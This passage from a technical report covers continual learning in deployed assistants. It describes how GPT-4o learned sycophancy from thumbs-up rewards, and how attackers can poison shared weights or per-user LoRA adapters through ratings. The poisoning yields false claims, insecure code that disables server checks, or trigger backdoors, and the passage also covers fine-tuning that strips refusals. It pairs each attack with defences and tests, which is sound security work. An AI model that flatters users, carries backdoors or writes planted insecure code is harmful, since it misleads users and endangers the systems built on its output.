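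A small invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the frank answer until w reaches one-third, and the flattering one after that. This shift can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is good, and testing each signal separately would not reveal it.

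Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a small A/B test. The automated tests looked good, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

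The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward. A model will tend to pass a test that measures what it was rewarded for. OpenAI also concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up today and lead to a bad decision next month, after a brief test has ended.

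By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm, and the rollback began the next day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

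The people who noticed something wrong before the launch were experts who had spent time with the model. A five-hour cycle leaves little room for that kind of testing. Cursor can partly rely on users often spotting broken code quickly, but an assistant that gives advice has no such safeguard. The example service does both kinds of work, so its operators should spend longer checking each update before release, even if that means training on slightly older data.

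### When a judge model supplies the score

Few users rate replies, but a second model can read the conversation and score nearly every reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model from what each user says after a reply. The system was built for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own devices.

A judge model uses each reply and the user's next message to score the reply +1, −1 or 0. The system runs the judge several times and takes the majority score. If the next message contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint. For example, if our first user types "shorter", the judge might return −1 and the hint "Keep the reply brief."

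The system then compares the model with itself. It calculates how likely each word fragment of the reply would be with the hint in the prompt and without it. For a fragment v, the training signal is

A(v) = w(v) · clip(log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt), −C, C)

where w(v) gives more weight to fragments that the model was already likely to write, and the clip stops any one difference from exceeding C. If the hint makes v more likely, training raises its probability when the hint is absent. The model gradually comes to answer as if someone had already given it the hint. Wang and colleagues add this to ordinary reinforcement learning on the votes. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5: when the model called a tool that did not exist, the company inserted a list of available tools at that point and trained the model towards the corrected probabilities.

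In the experiments, a language model played three users: a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions needed before the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. They compared the agent with Mem0 and Cognee, which store lessons outside the weights.

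| Method | One model for all three users | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training clearly beat memory only when the three users shared a model. Their preferences could coexist because each user gave the agent a different job, so the request showed which style to use. On the example service, people who want short replies and people who want long ones send the same kinds of request. The experiment didn't cover this case, and the averaging problem suggests that shared training would do much worse in it.

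The success criteria were also simple, such as whether a grading response reached 100 tokens or a comment contained a phrase like "well done!". It would be harder to satisfy real users and to tell whether they were satisfied.

A judge model provides more training signal than human ratings do, but it makes a different kind of error. Human ratings vary a great deal, and much of that variation cancels out in a large batch. If a judge consistently mistakes politeness for satisfaction, a larger batch only reinforces the mistake. Taking a majority vote over several ratings from the same judge doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time. A bigger judge may not help much either. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 4-billion-parameter judge with one twice that size, the results were very similar.

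The judge also relies on the next message, so it would miss the faulty database pattern as long as users were happy with the code. A judge that inspected the code could catch it. Before using either kind of judge, the operators should have people mark a random sample of the same replies and check where the judge's marks differ from theirs.

Training on hints can cause drift too. In one of Wang and colleagues' tool-use tests, replies kept getting longer when training gave too little weight to whether the task succeeded. By the end of training, half of the replies hit the length limit without the clip, compared with a fifth with it.

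### Forgetting

Even with a perfect reward, training can make a model forget earlier skills, because the training loss measures only the new task. If a weight affects both database code and French grammar, training on database code will adjust it to lower the database loss, even if the model's French grammar gets worse. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

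The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones so that the loss covers both. This works, but the operator has to replay more material as the model learns more, and a modern model has been through several rounds of training whose results all need protecting. Another approach penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which also limits how much it can learn.

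In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried changing far fewer parameters. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model reads only 128 for each token. The slots are parameters, so this memory is part of the shared weights, unlike the memory records discussed in this report.

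Some slots store something close to a particular fact, while others help with grammar or general knowledge. To leave the general ones alone, the method scores each slot i on a batch of new text:

score(i) = (share of the batch's reads that go to i) × log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot scores high if the new fact uses it heavily and other text seldom does. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

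Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its F1 score, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after training a LoRA and 11% after sparse fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. A LoRA that everyone uses can therefore damage old abilities almost as badly as full fine-tuning, which matters for operators who expect a small adapter to be safe.

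These percentages depend on the training settings. The 89% and 71% come from runs with AdamW, a common algorithm for choosing the size of each training step, whereas the sparse runs used the simpler SGD. With SGD, one LoRA scored 0.09 on the old questions, about a third lower than the 0.14 scored by runs whose updates were too small to teach the model anything. It also learned less than the sparse method, scoring 0.58 on the new facts compared with above 0.7. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot the least.

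An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that are already trained, and reports quick learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged the model's mathematical reasoning. The experiments in both papers mainly teach facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. It is still unknown whether sparse updates can teach a skill, such as writing safe database code.

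Until then, operators must rely on their gate to detect forgetting, and frequent updates make that harder. A service that ships a checkpoint every five hours could ship about 33 in a week. If each one reduced some ability by 0.1%, too little for most tests to detect, the ability would be about 3% lower by the end of the week. Operators should therefore compare each new version with both the one it replaces and a checkpoint from a month earlier.

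### Who trains on live traffic

Most large laboratories still release models in separate steps. OpenAI was already using ChatGPT ratings in 2025, but in occasional updates, with five major ones in about a year. No large laboratory appears to have described a continuous loop like Cursor's for a general chatbot. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, argues that laboratories throw away their most valuable data, because running models for users takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power and contributes almost nothing to improving the models. OpenAI's use of ratings shows that this is overstated.

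SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closest to updating a large general model from live traffic. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained the model together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of them from developers working with agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported the joint training. The Cursor data was recorded use, and Cursor doesn't describe Grok 4.5 as learning from live traffic. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the product Grok Build in November, so SpaceX now owns both Cursor's live training loop and a large general model. Aigazine reported a weekly cycle of user feedback, training and A/B tests for an earlier model, Grok 4.20, but its account is second-hand and deserves little weight.

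Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's. If the company that renamed its interface had its own version, an update would affect 200 users instead of 100,000. But at ten requests per person per day, with 1% of requests rated, they would produce only 20 ratings a day.

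## Poisoning shared weights through user feedback

Users unintentionally taught GPT-4o to flatter them, but an attacker can use the same rating buttons to change a shared model on purpose. Operators often assume that one person's ratings have little effect among everyone else's. The example service collects 140,000 ratings in two weeks, so an attacker who rates 100 replies in that time supplies 0.07% of the total.

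*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why people have treated user ratings as low-risk. Earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge. Users also can't write the training examples, because they only rate what the model wrote. The team, from MIT and IBM, tested all of this.

### An attacker who can only prompt and rate

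The simulated attacker had an ordinary account and could choose what to ask and how to rate the replies, but the model wrote every reply. He gave a thumbs-up to replies that contained a false claim and a thumbs-down to correct ones. The team mixed his ratings with ordinary preference data, trained the model with KTO, and then asked it about the same topic without the attacker's wording. The main results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, and the team cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B.

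A model can learn something false from its own output because it will write many sentences that it wouldn't normally assert, for instance in a story or because the user asked for them. The log holds only the request, the reply and the thumbs-up. Training makes that reply more likely after that request, and because the same weights handle every request, it also makes similar replies more likely after similar requests. Part of the change is tied to the attacker's odd wording and part to the topic. After enough examples, the part tied to the topic can affect the model's answer when somebody else asks a plain question about it.

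The attack works only if the model already writes the false claim some of the time, because the attacker needs examples to reward. If the model always writes it, training has little left to increase. Stronger models can also meet this condition. GPT-5 wrote the false statement in 43% of trials with the attacker's prompts, though the team did not go on to train it.

The percentages below show how often the trained model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

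| Target and training method | Poisoned examples | Multiple-choice tests | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% before, up to 65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 34% before, 81% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news, KTO | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 34% before, 73% after | – |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% after | 60% after |
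| Invented facts, KTO, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% after |
| Invented animals, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% after | 5% after |

The multiple-choice tests offered two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. One version of the attack on the invented animals reached 51%, and a version that included the target question reached 65%. Much of the effect was therefore to make the model uncertain about something it had previously answered correctly. The false claims rarely appeared in answers to open questions, which are what most users ask. Even when half of the training data was poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained them.

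The insecure code is the most worrying result for the example service. The attacker got the model to write code that switches off the check that a program is connected to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier than planting a fact because the model could already write both versions of the code, and the attack only had to make the insecure one more likely. An attacker could similarly reinforce the faulty database pattern with a few hundred thumbs-ups. The operators would struggle to tell these from honest ratings, since users are already happy with that code.

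The effect was much weaker under DPO than under KTO, at 11% against as much as 65% on the same data, though the team describes the two as comparable. The experiment suggests that KTO isn't the only vulnerable method, but one run with one setting is little evidence of how well DPO would resist poisoning.

In a separate run, the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves instead of having the attacker prompt the model to produce them. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open answers, so preference training can teach factual claims as well as style. Limiting users to ratings gives the model some protection, because the rating-only attack had far less effect on open answers.

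The models and training sets were small, and commercial services may have safeguards that the team couldn't examine. However, the 1-to-100 mixture is realistic, because one person would match it on the example service by rating 100 replies in a day, if the operators trained on that day's ratings.

### Why more clean ratings may not help

Suppose that a training set has m poisoned ratings and n clean ones. Each poisoned rating contributes a gradient g towards the false claim, while the clean ratings concern other topics and on average push neither way. With batches of B ratings, the average gradient towards the claim is only g · m/(m + n). But one pass through the data takes (m + n)/B steps. If each step has size η, the total movement is

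(m + n)/B × η × g · m/(m + n) = ηmg/B

The number of clean ratings cancels out, because adding more of them makes each step less poisonous but also adds more steps. This is a simplification, since g shrinks as the model learns the claim, but it fits what Hillel and colleagues found. They similarly suggest that the poisoned examples all push in one direction and the clean ones are mostly unrelated to it.

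The cancellation depends on how the operator trains. If the operator uses a larger data set to make batches larger, and keeps the number and size of steps the same, dilution does weaken the attack. It also weakens the effect of useful feedback that only a fixed number of users can give.

The risk of poisoning also depends on the topic. People who rate answers about a popular programming language will push back against a false claim about it, but few people will rate answers about an obscure software package. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of product ratings, where a single malicious reviewer did the most damage when honest reviews were scarce. The simulation didn't involve training a model, but feedback on rare topics has the same shortage of honest ratings.

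*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution on a much larger scale, during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. The team planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The team trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents.

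At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the example service's model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

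A poisoned share of less than 0.1% of ratings is therefore no evidence of safety. But the figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't carry over to ratings, because Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote the training text, whereas someone who rates replies has to work with what the model produces. Clean data also hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, while a false claim about a known subject has to overcome what the model already learned. With 5,000 poisoned examples, Hillel and colleagues got their invented facts into only 16% of open answers.

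Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. A service that keeps training its model might benefit from this, provided the attacker stops submitting ratings.

### Learning only from which version wins

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes BBoxER, a method that gives an attacker much less opportunity to poison the weights because it does not compute gradients from the data.

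1. An algorithm makes a random change to a small part of the model.
2. The operator compares the changed model with the best version so far, for instance by a majority vote of users.
3. The algorithm learns which version won and uses that result to choose the next change.

In ordinary training, every batch produces a gradient with a separate number for each trainable weight. For the full example model, that is 8 billion numbers, and poisoned examples help set the gradient's direction. BBoxER gets only a single yes or no from each comparison of two versions of the model. An attacker can only change the result of a close vote between two versions that the algorithm proposed, and can't supply a new direction for the weights.

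Labiad and colleagues put a limit on how often this would matter:

P(the final model changes) ≤ b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

Here b is the number of comparisons, s is the number of independent votes in each, and m is now the number of votes the attacker can alter in each. Altering m votes can reverse a result only if the honest count is within m of a tie, which leaves 2m + 1 possible counts. The formula multiplies 2m + 1 by an upper limit on the probability of any one count, and then by b.

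That limit appears to be too small by a factor of two. If 100 people vote at random, the chance of exactly 50 votes on each side is about 8%, but 1/√(2πs) with s = 100 gives 4%. Doubling the whole limit corrects this.

Suppose that all 100,000 users of the example service vote in each of ten comparisons and an attacker alters five votes each time. The published formula gives

10 × 11 / √(2π × 100,000) ≈ 0.14

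and the corrected one gives 0.28. The attacker would therefore change the final model at most 28% of the time, and not necessarily into the model he wants. With 150 comparisons, a number the team often used, the published bound exceeds 1 once the attacker alters three votes per comparison. The corrected bound exceeds 1 with a single altered vote. A probability is never above 1, so at that point the formula guarantees nothing.

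The bound covers the worst case, in which honest users are evenly split every time. If they prefer one version by 52% to 48%, the attacker has to alter about 2,000 of the 100,000 votes. A real system may therefore resist poisoning much better than the bound guarantees.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 10,000 ratings a day, collecting the 100,000 votes for one comparison takes ten days, and 150 comparisons take about four years. Labiad and colleagues used a fixed set of school mathematics problems instead of live votes. In one set of runs, 300 comparisons raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and 1,200 raised it by 3.9, while five passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 7.9. Their main security experiments tested whether an outsider could tell which examples the model had trained on. The argument that BBoxER resists poisoning is mathematical.

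### Caps and clipping for each account

The simplest defence for the example service is to cap how many ratings from one account can be used in a training run. With a cap of five, the 100 poisoned ratings in the financial news experiment would require 20 accounts, and 5,000 would require 1,000 accounts, or 1% of all users. The cap has to cover the whole run, because a cap of five a day would allow 70 ratings from one account in two weeks. Honest users would lose few ratings, since 140,000 ratings from 100,000 users is an average of 1.4 each.

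A per-account cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't stop a group, and free accounts cost almost nothing to create. Operators could count ratings only from paying accounts or accounts with a few months of normal use. Hillel and colleagues did not test any such limit against their attack.

Some ratings move the weights more than others, so the operators can also clip each account's contribution. If gᵤ is the gradient from all of user u's ratings in a batch, the service uses

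gᵤ × min(1, C / ‖gᵤ‖)

where ‖gᵤ‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the greatest length allowed. In a batch from 10,000 accounts, 20 colluding accounts can then shift the average gradient by at most 0.2% of C. Small shifts in the same direction still add up over many steps.

Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped gradients. Its purpose is to hide whether a given person's data was in the training set, and it does so by limiting how much that data can affect the result. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) gives the standard definition. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and any set S of possible outcomes,

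P(outcome from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a training run without an attacker has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that makes a certain false claim. If we ignore δ and set ε to 1, one hostile account can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. Each additional account multiplies the limit by e, so the limit is about 15% for five accounts and exceeds 100% for seven. To keep the chance below 1% with 20 hostile accounts, the operators would need an ε of about 0.1.

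That is far stricter than the ε of 8 that Labiad and colleagues used for private training in their comparison. At an ε of 8, even one hostile contribution multiplies the limit by almost 3,000, so the formula would give no useful protection here. Their privately trained model also improved by only 2.1 points. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes differential privacy as offering statistical guarantees in limited poisoning scenarios.

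Differentially private training usually clips the gradient of each example separately, so a user who contributes many examples can influence the model more than one who contributes few. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests methods that protect all of a user's data together, including one that takes a fixed number of gradients from each user. The experiments measure the trade-off between privacy and the model's usefulness, so they don't show how well these methods would stop an attacker from poisoning the model.

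The noise also grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. Training all 8 billion would require about 45 times as much noise as training a shared adapter with 4 million, so the adapter is more practical for private training. The limit also applies to honest users, so if it stops 20 hostile accounts from teaching the model anything, it also stops 20 specialists from correcting a real mistake.

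### Removing influential examples and voting between models

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend DPO against an attacker who reverses some of the preferences in a data set. In the simple models they analyse, they can calculate before training how much each reversal would change the gradient. Their method removes or down-weights the K pairs where a reversal would do the most harm, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker reversed.

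The method was tested on three public preference data sets, but mostly with models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. The operator must supply an upper limit, K, on the number of reversed pairs, and removing good pairs distorts the training. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* creates new examples instead of reversing old ones, so the method may not work against it.

A group that watches each new checkpoint can also change its tactics between updates. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against this kind of attacker and tests them on a simple reward model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter assistant is much more complex.

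*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides stronger experimental evidence for a defence that needs more computation. The defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on every word fragment. If the winning fragment leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k training examples can't alter that choice, even if each change completely corrupts one model. In the paper's tests, the defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

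The example service should put all of an account's ratings in the same part. Twenty hostile accounts could then corrupt at most 20 models, and a lead of 41 votes would be safe. To get that lead, the service must run at least 41 models for every fragment of every reply, and if it runs only 41, they must all agree. If the service instead scattered the hostile accounts' 100 ratings at random, those ratings might corrupt 100 models, and it would need at least 201. Ghitu and Wicker reduce the computation by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakens the guarantee. They also found that guarantees were weaker for models trained with DPO than for those trained on example answers.

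### Agreement between independent accounts

Much of an attacker's power comes from choosing what to rate. Operators can take that choice away by having other people confirm a lesson before the model trains on it.

The service should pick reviewers at random rather than wait for several accounts to agree, because one person who controls 20 accounts can make them all agree. If 20 of the 100,000 accounts are hostile, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers are hostile is about 1 in 8 million. To protect privacy, reviewers should see a rewritten question, not another customer's conversation. Random reviewers may know nothing about a rare software package, in which case the service needs an expert or should leave the lesson out.

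Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes attached to posts, faces a related problem. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) includes resistance to manipulation among its requirements, meaning that a note's estimated quality should stay close to what the honest ratings alone would give, even when some raters act strategically. However, most replies from an assistant have one reader, rather than the many raters a note has.

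How to protect model training in general from manipulated feedback is still an open question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who understand how a system combines their ratings can have a reason to misreport them. It suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than simple averages and asking raters for more context.

### Tests for poisoned lessons

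The gate needs tests for particular claims and code patterns, because general benchmarks can miss poisoning. When Hillel and colleagues wrote false claims directly into the training data, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

A strong effect is easy to find if the operators know which kind of request to test. If 60% of the answers to one kind of coding request are insecure, operators who test 20 such requests will almost certainly find the problem. If a false claim appears in only 5% of open answers, they will miss it 36% of the time with 20 questions, and they need 90 questions to reduce that to 1%. They should also ask the old checkpoint the same questions, since it may already have made the same mistake.

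Operators can't test every possible claim, but they can use the ratings to choose which ones to test. They can look for topics where a few accounts gave an unusual number of thumbs-ups, remove any special instructions from those requests, and ask the model the questions again. They can also leave out of training any ratings on replies that repeat a statement the user supplied. Honest users also ask for repetition when they want a text translated or corrected, so this shouldn't count as evidence against an account. Hillel and colleagues' results support this kind of testing, but the team did not try it as a defence.

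A question that doesn't contain the trigger won't reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally without it, so the gate should also run a sample of the original requests from the training set, with any odd phrases left in.

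## Training and isolating an adapter for each user

The defences for shared weights are meant to limit how much one account can change everybody's answers. Training a separate adapter for each user builds that limit into the service. An attacker who gives a thumbs-up to 100 false replies changes only the adapter the service loads for his own requests. But the operators have to train, store and test 100,000 adapters.

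### The training procedure

For the user who wants short answers, the operators could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the rank and the weight matrices. A common choice is the query and value matrices in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words in the text. The query matrix helps determine which earlier words matter, and the value matrix determines what information they contribute. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, adapt these two matrices at rank 8. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, use rank 4 for their personal adapters.
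2. Gather her data. Each reply that she shortened gives a request and an answer to copy. The original reply and her edited version also form a preference pair, so the operators could train with DPO, as Schneider and colleagues do.
3. Decide when to train. Park and colleagues saw small gains from ten past items, but waiting for a few dozen edited replies would leave some for testing.
4. Train the adapter. Kim and Kim pass over each batch of a user's new data twice.
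5. Test the adapter on replies left out of training. Kim and Kim hold back the most recent 10% of each period, which checks whether the adapter predicts what the user does next.
6. Save the adapter with the version of the base model, a list of the training examples and the test results.
7. Load it when she sends a request. The service should identify her from her login and never from anything in the prompt.

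The test in step 5 is weak for most users. For a user who has left 40 edited replies, 10% is only four. The operators can get a little more information from those four by measuring the loss on every word fragment. If the adapter still shows no clear gain, they should serve the base model.

A less obvious problem at step 7 is that one user's adapter can affect another user's answers even when the service loads the right file for both. Services often save the intermediate results for a long prompt that many requests share, such as standing instructions, to avoid processing it again. An adapter on the value matrices changes those results, so the service needs to save them separately for each adapter.

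### Storage and serving

For a matrix with d rows and k columns, a LoRA of rank r has r(d + k) parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a public model the same size as the example's, has 32 layers. In each one the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix is 1,024 by 4,096. At rank 4, the adapter needs

query: 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768
value: 4 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 20,480
all layers: 32 × (32,768 + 20,480) = 1,703,936

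At two bytes per parameter, this comes to about 3.4 megabytes per user and 340 gigabytes for 100,000 users, which fits on a single large disk. Storing a complete 16-gigabyte model for each of those users would take 1.6 million gigabytes in total. Schneider and colleagues store 2 to 5 megabytes per user, including a few other small files.

Adapters can be much larger. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that trains new 85-megabyte adapters during use to correct its mistakes. Storing one adapter of that size for every user of the example service would take 8.5 terabytes.

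To serve many adapters at once, the service computes each user's correction separately. An adapted layer turns its input x into

h = W₀x + Bᵤ(Aᵤx)

The graphics processor can load W₀ once and apply it to a whole batch of requests from different users. Only the small second term needs each user's own matrices. The Punica software gathers these matrices and does the small multiplications together, and S-LoRA serves thousands of adapters from one base model, as Schneider and colleagues note in their review of such systems.

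A million requests a day is about 12 a second. If each reply takes ten seconds to write, about 120 replies are in progress at any moment, and their adapters occupy 0.4 gigabytes alongside the base model's 16. The service can keep the other adapters in ordinary memory or on disk. An adapter adds only 0.02% to the weights used for a request, but copying it to the processor and running many small multiplications slow the service by more than that. Operators should measure the delay on their own hardware at their busiest hour.

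A LoRA applies the same correction to every request. If the first user's adapter has learned to shorten replies, it may also shorten a contract she asks the assistant to draft. The agent in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* avoids some of this by loading an adapter only when the new task is similar enough to the one that produced it. In its tests, no adapter from one benchmark was observed loading on another at a similarity threshold of 0.55. Below 0.35, adapters from other benchmarks sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

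### When the base model changes

Training fits BᵤAᵤ to a specific W₀. If the operators replace W₀ with W₁, the service computes W₁ + BᵤAᵤ, a combination that nobody has trained or tested. If the new checkpoint already writes shorter replies, the old adapter would shorten them again, and the first user might get one-line answers. The old adapter won't fit at all if the new model's layers have a different shape.

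Khan, Tan and colleagues call per-user adapters brittle because developers keep updating the base models. Schneider and colleagues' approach also requires new personal adapters for each new base model. Operators must therefore keep every user's training examples or be able to rebuild them from logs.

At the 20 seconds per run that Tan and colleagues (2025) measured, retraining 100,000 adapters takes two million seconds, or 23 days on one processor. With 23 processors the work takes a day, which is manageable twice a year. At Cursor's pace of 33 checkpoints a week, a service would need about 110 processors doing nothing except retraining personal adapters. Operators who want both kinds of learning should update the shared weights rarely, and keep the old base model running for each user until their new adapter has passed its tests.

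### Attacks inside one account

With separate training runs, one user's data can't change another user's adapter. Schneider and colleagues found almost no contamination between users in their system, though they tested only four invented profiles. This separation depends on the service training and loading adapters correctly, so it fails if a programming error mixes up two users' files.

Isolating an adapter doesn't protect it from bad data in the user's own history. Suppose the first user asks the assistant to follow a supplier's coding guide in which someone has planted an insecure pattern. She keeps ten of the resulting replies because the code runs. Those ten make up a quarter of the 40 examples her adapter trains on, but would be only ten of the 140,000 ratings in the shared model's two-week training set.

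A small adapter can learn such a lesson, even one that stays hidden. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably implant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter.

Someone who breaks into a user's account can train the adapter to write insecure code in a few days by keeping insecure code and deleting the safe versions. Recovering the account doesn't undo this training, so the operators should also restore a version of the adapter from before the break-in. The attack affects only one user's adapter, but if that user writes software for a company, the company may run the code it produces.

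A user's messages affect the weights most directly when the model trains during the conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies an attacker who only sends such a model ordinary chat messages. The attacks succeeded more often when the model updated its weights than in matching sessions without updates. Most of this increase disappeared when the researchers had the model answer the same attack messages but trained it on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same topic. The increase therefore came mainly from training on the attacker's messages.

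An existing detector of unsafe training missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B. It used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Screening the messages themselves flagged every attack sequence before its final request. The operators should therefore check each item before it enters a personal training set, and leave out pasted documents unless the user's edits to the reply show what she wanted. They should also count how many legitimate messages the screen rejects, because a user with 40 examples can't spare many.

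### Losing safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, as Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2023. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and warns that harmless data from one user may gradually weaken refusals too. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* also says that a model's safety behaviour degrades easily under low-rank adaptation or harmless training data.

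How much training degrades a model's safety depends heavily on the data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how often attacks got a harmful answer from a model after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 55.2% | 9.4% |
| Examples that give the model a new identity | 53.9% | 28.8% |
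| Backdoor data, trigger present | 80.0% | 16.4% |
| Backdoor data, trigger absent | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Database queries | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| School mathematics | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Ordinary work on databases or mathematics left the rate below 4%. The identity examples are more worrying for a personal assistant because they teach the model to act as a completely obedient helper and needn't contain anything harmful. A user who rewards the assistant for dropping every caveat trains it in a somewhat similar way. The first user could do so by accident if the opening paragraphs she deletes sometimes contain warnings.

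Constrained fine-tuning limits how far training can move the model's probabilities, most tightly at the start of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. It lowered the database score only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.4%, but lowered the mathematics score from 42.0% to 36.5%. The constraint could be a problem for short answers, since the opening is what the first user wants to change.

A more recent paper, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), trains small adapters (rank-16 LoRAs) on between 5 and 100 harmful examples in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also tests whether a provider that runs the training can defend against the harm by freezing some of the layers. Freezing layers helped when harmful examples had got into the data by accident, but it did not protect against an attacker who decides how much of the data is harmful.

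On the example service, each user largely decides what goes into their own training set, so someone who wants an assistant that never refuses could train one. Isolation protects the other 99,999 users from that adapter, but it doesn't protect people outside the service whom its owner wants to harm.

The operators can also correct an adapter after training. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards to find the directions of change associated with safe behaviour. It then splits each adapter's update into parts that lie fully, partly or not at all within those directions. It keeps the first part whole and shrinks the other two instead of deleting them, because they may also hold the skill the adapter was meant to learn. In tests with deliberately harmful data, this substantially reduced successful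 attacks while keeping most of the gain from fine-tuning.

Operators still need to test the adapters, whichever of these methods they use. Sending 100 harmful requests to each of 100,000 adapters would produce ten million replies, as many as the service normally produces in ten days. Sending 20 to each would produce two days' worth, and would have an 88% chance of catching an adapter that answers one harmful request in ten. The operators could send 20 requests to most adapters and 100 to those whose users often delete warnings or argue with refusals.

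### Adapters built from other people's data

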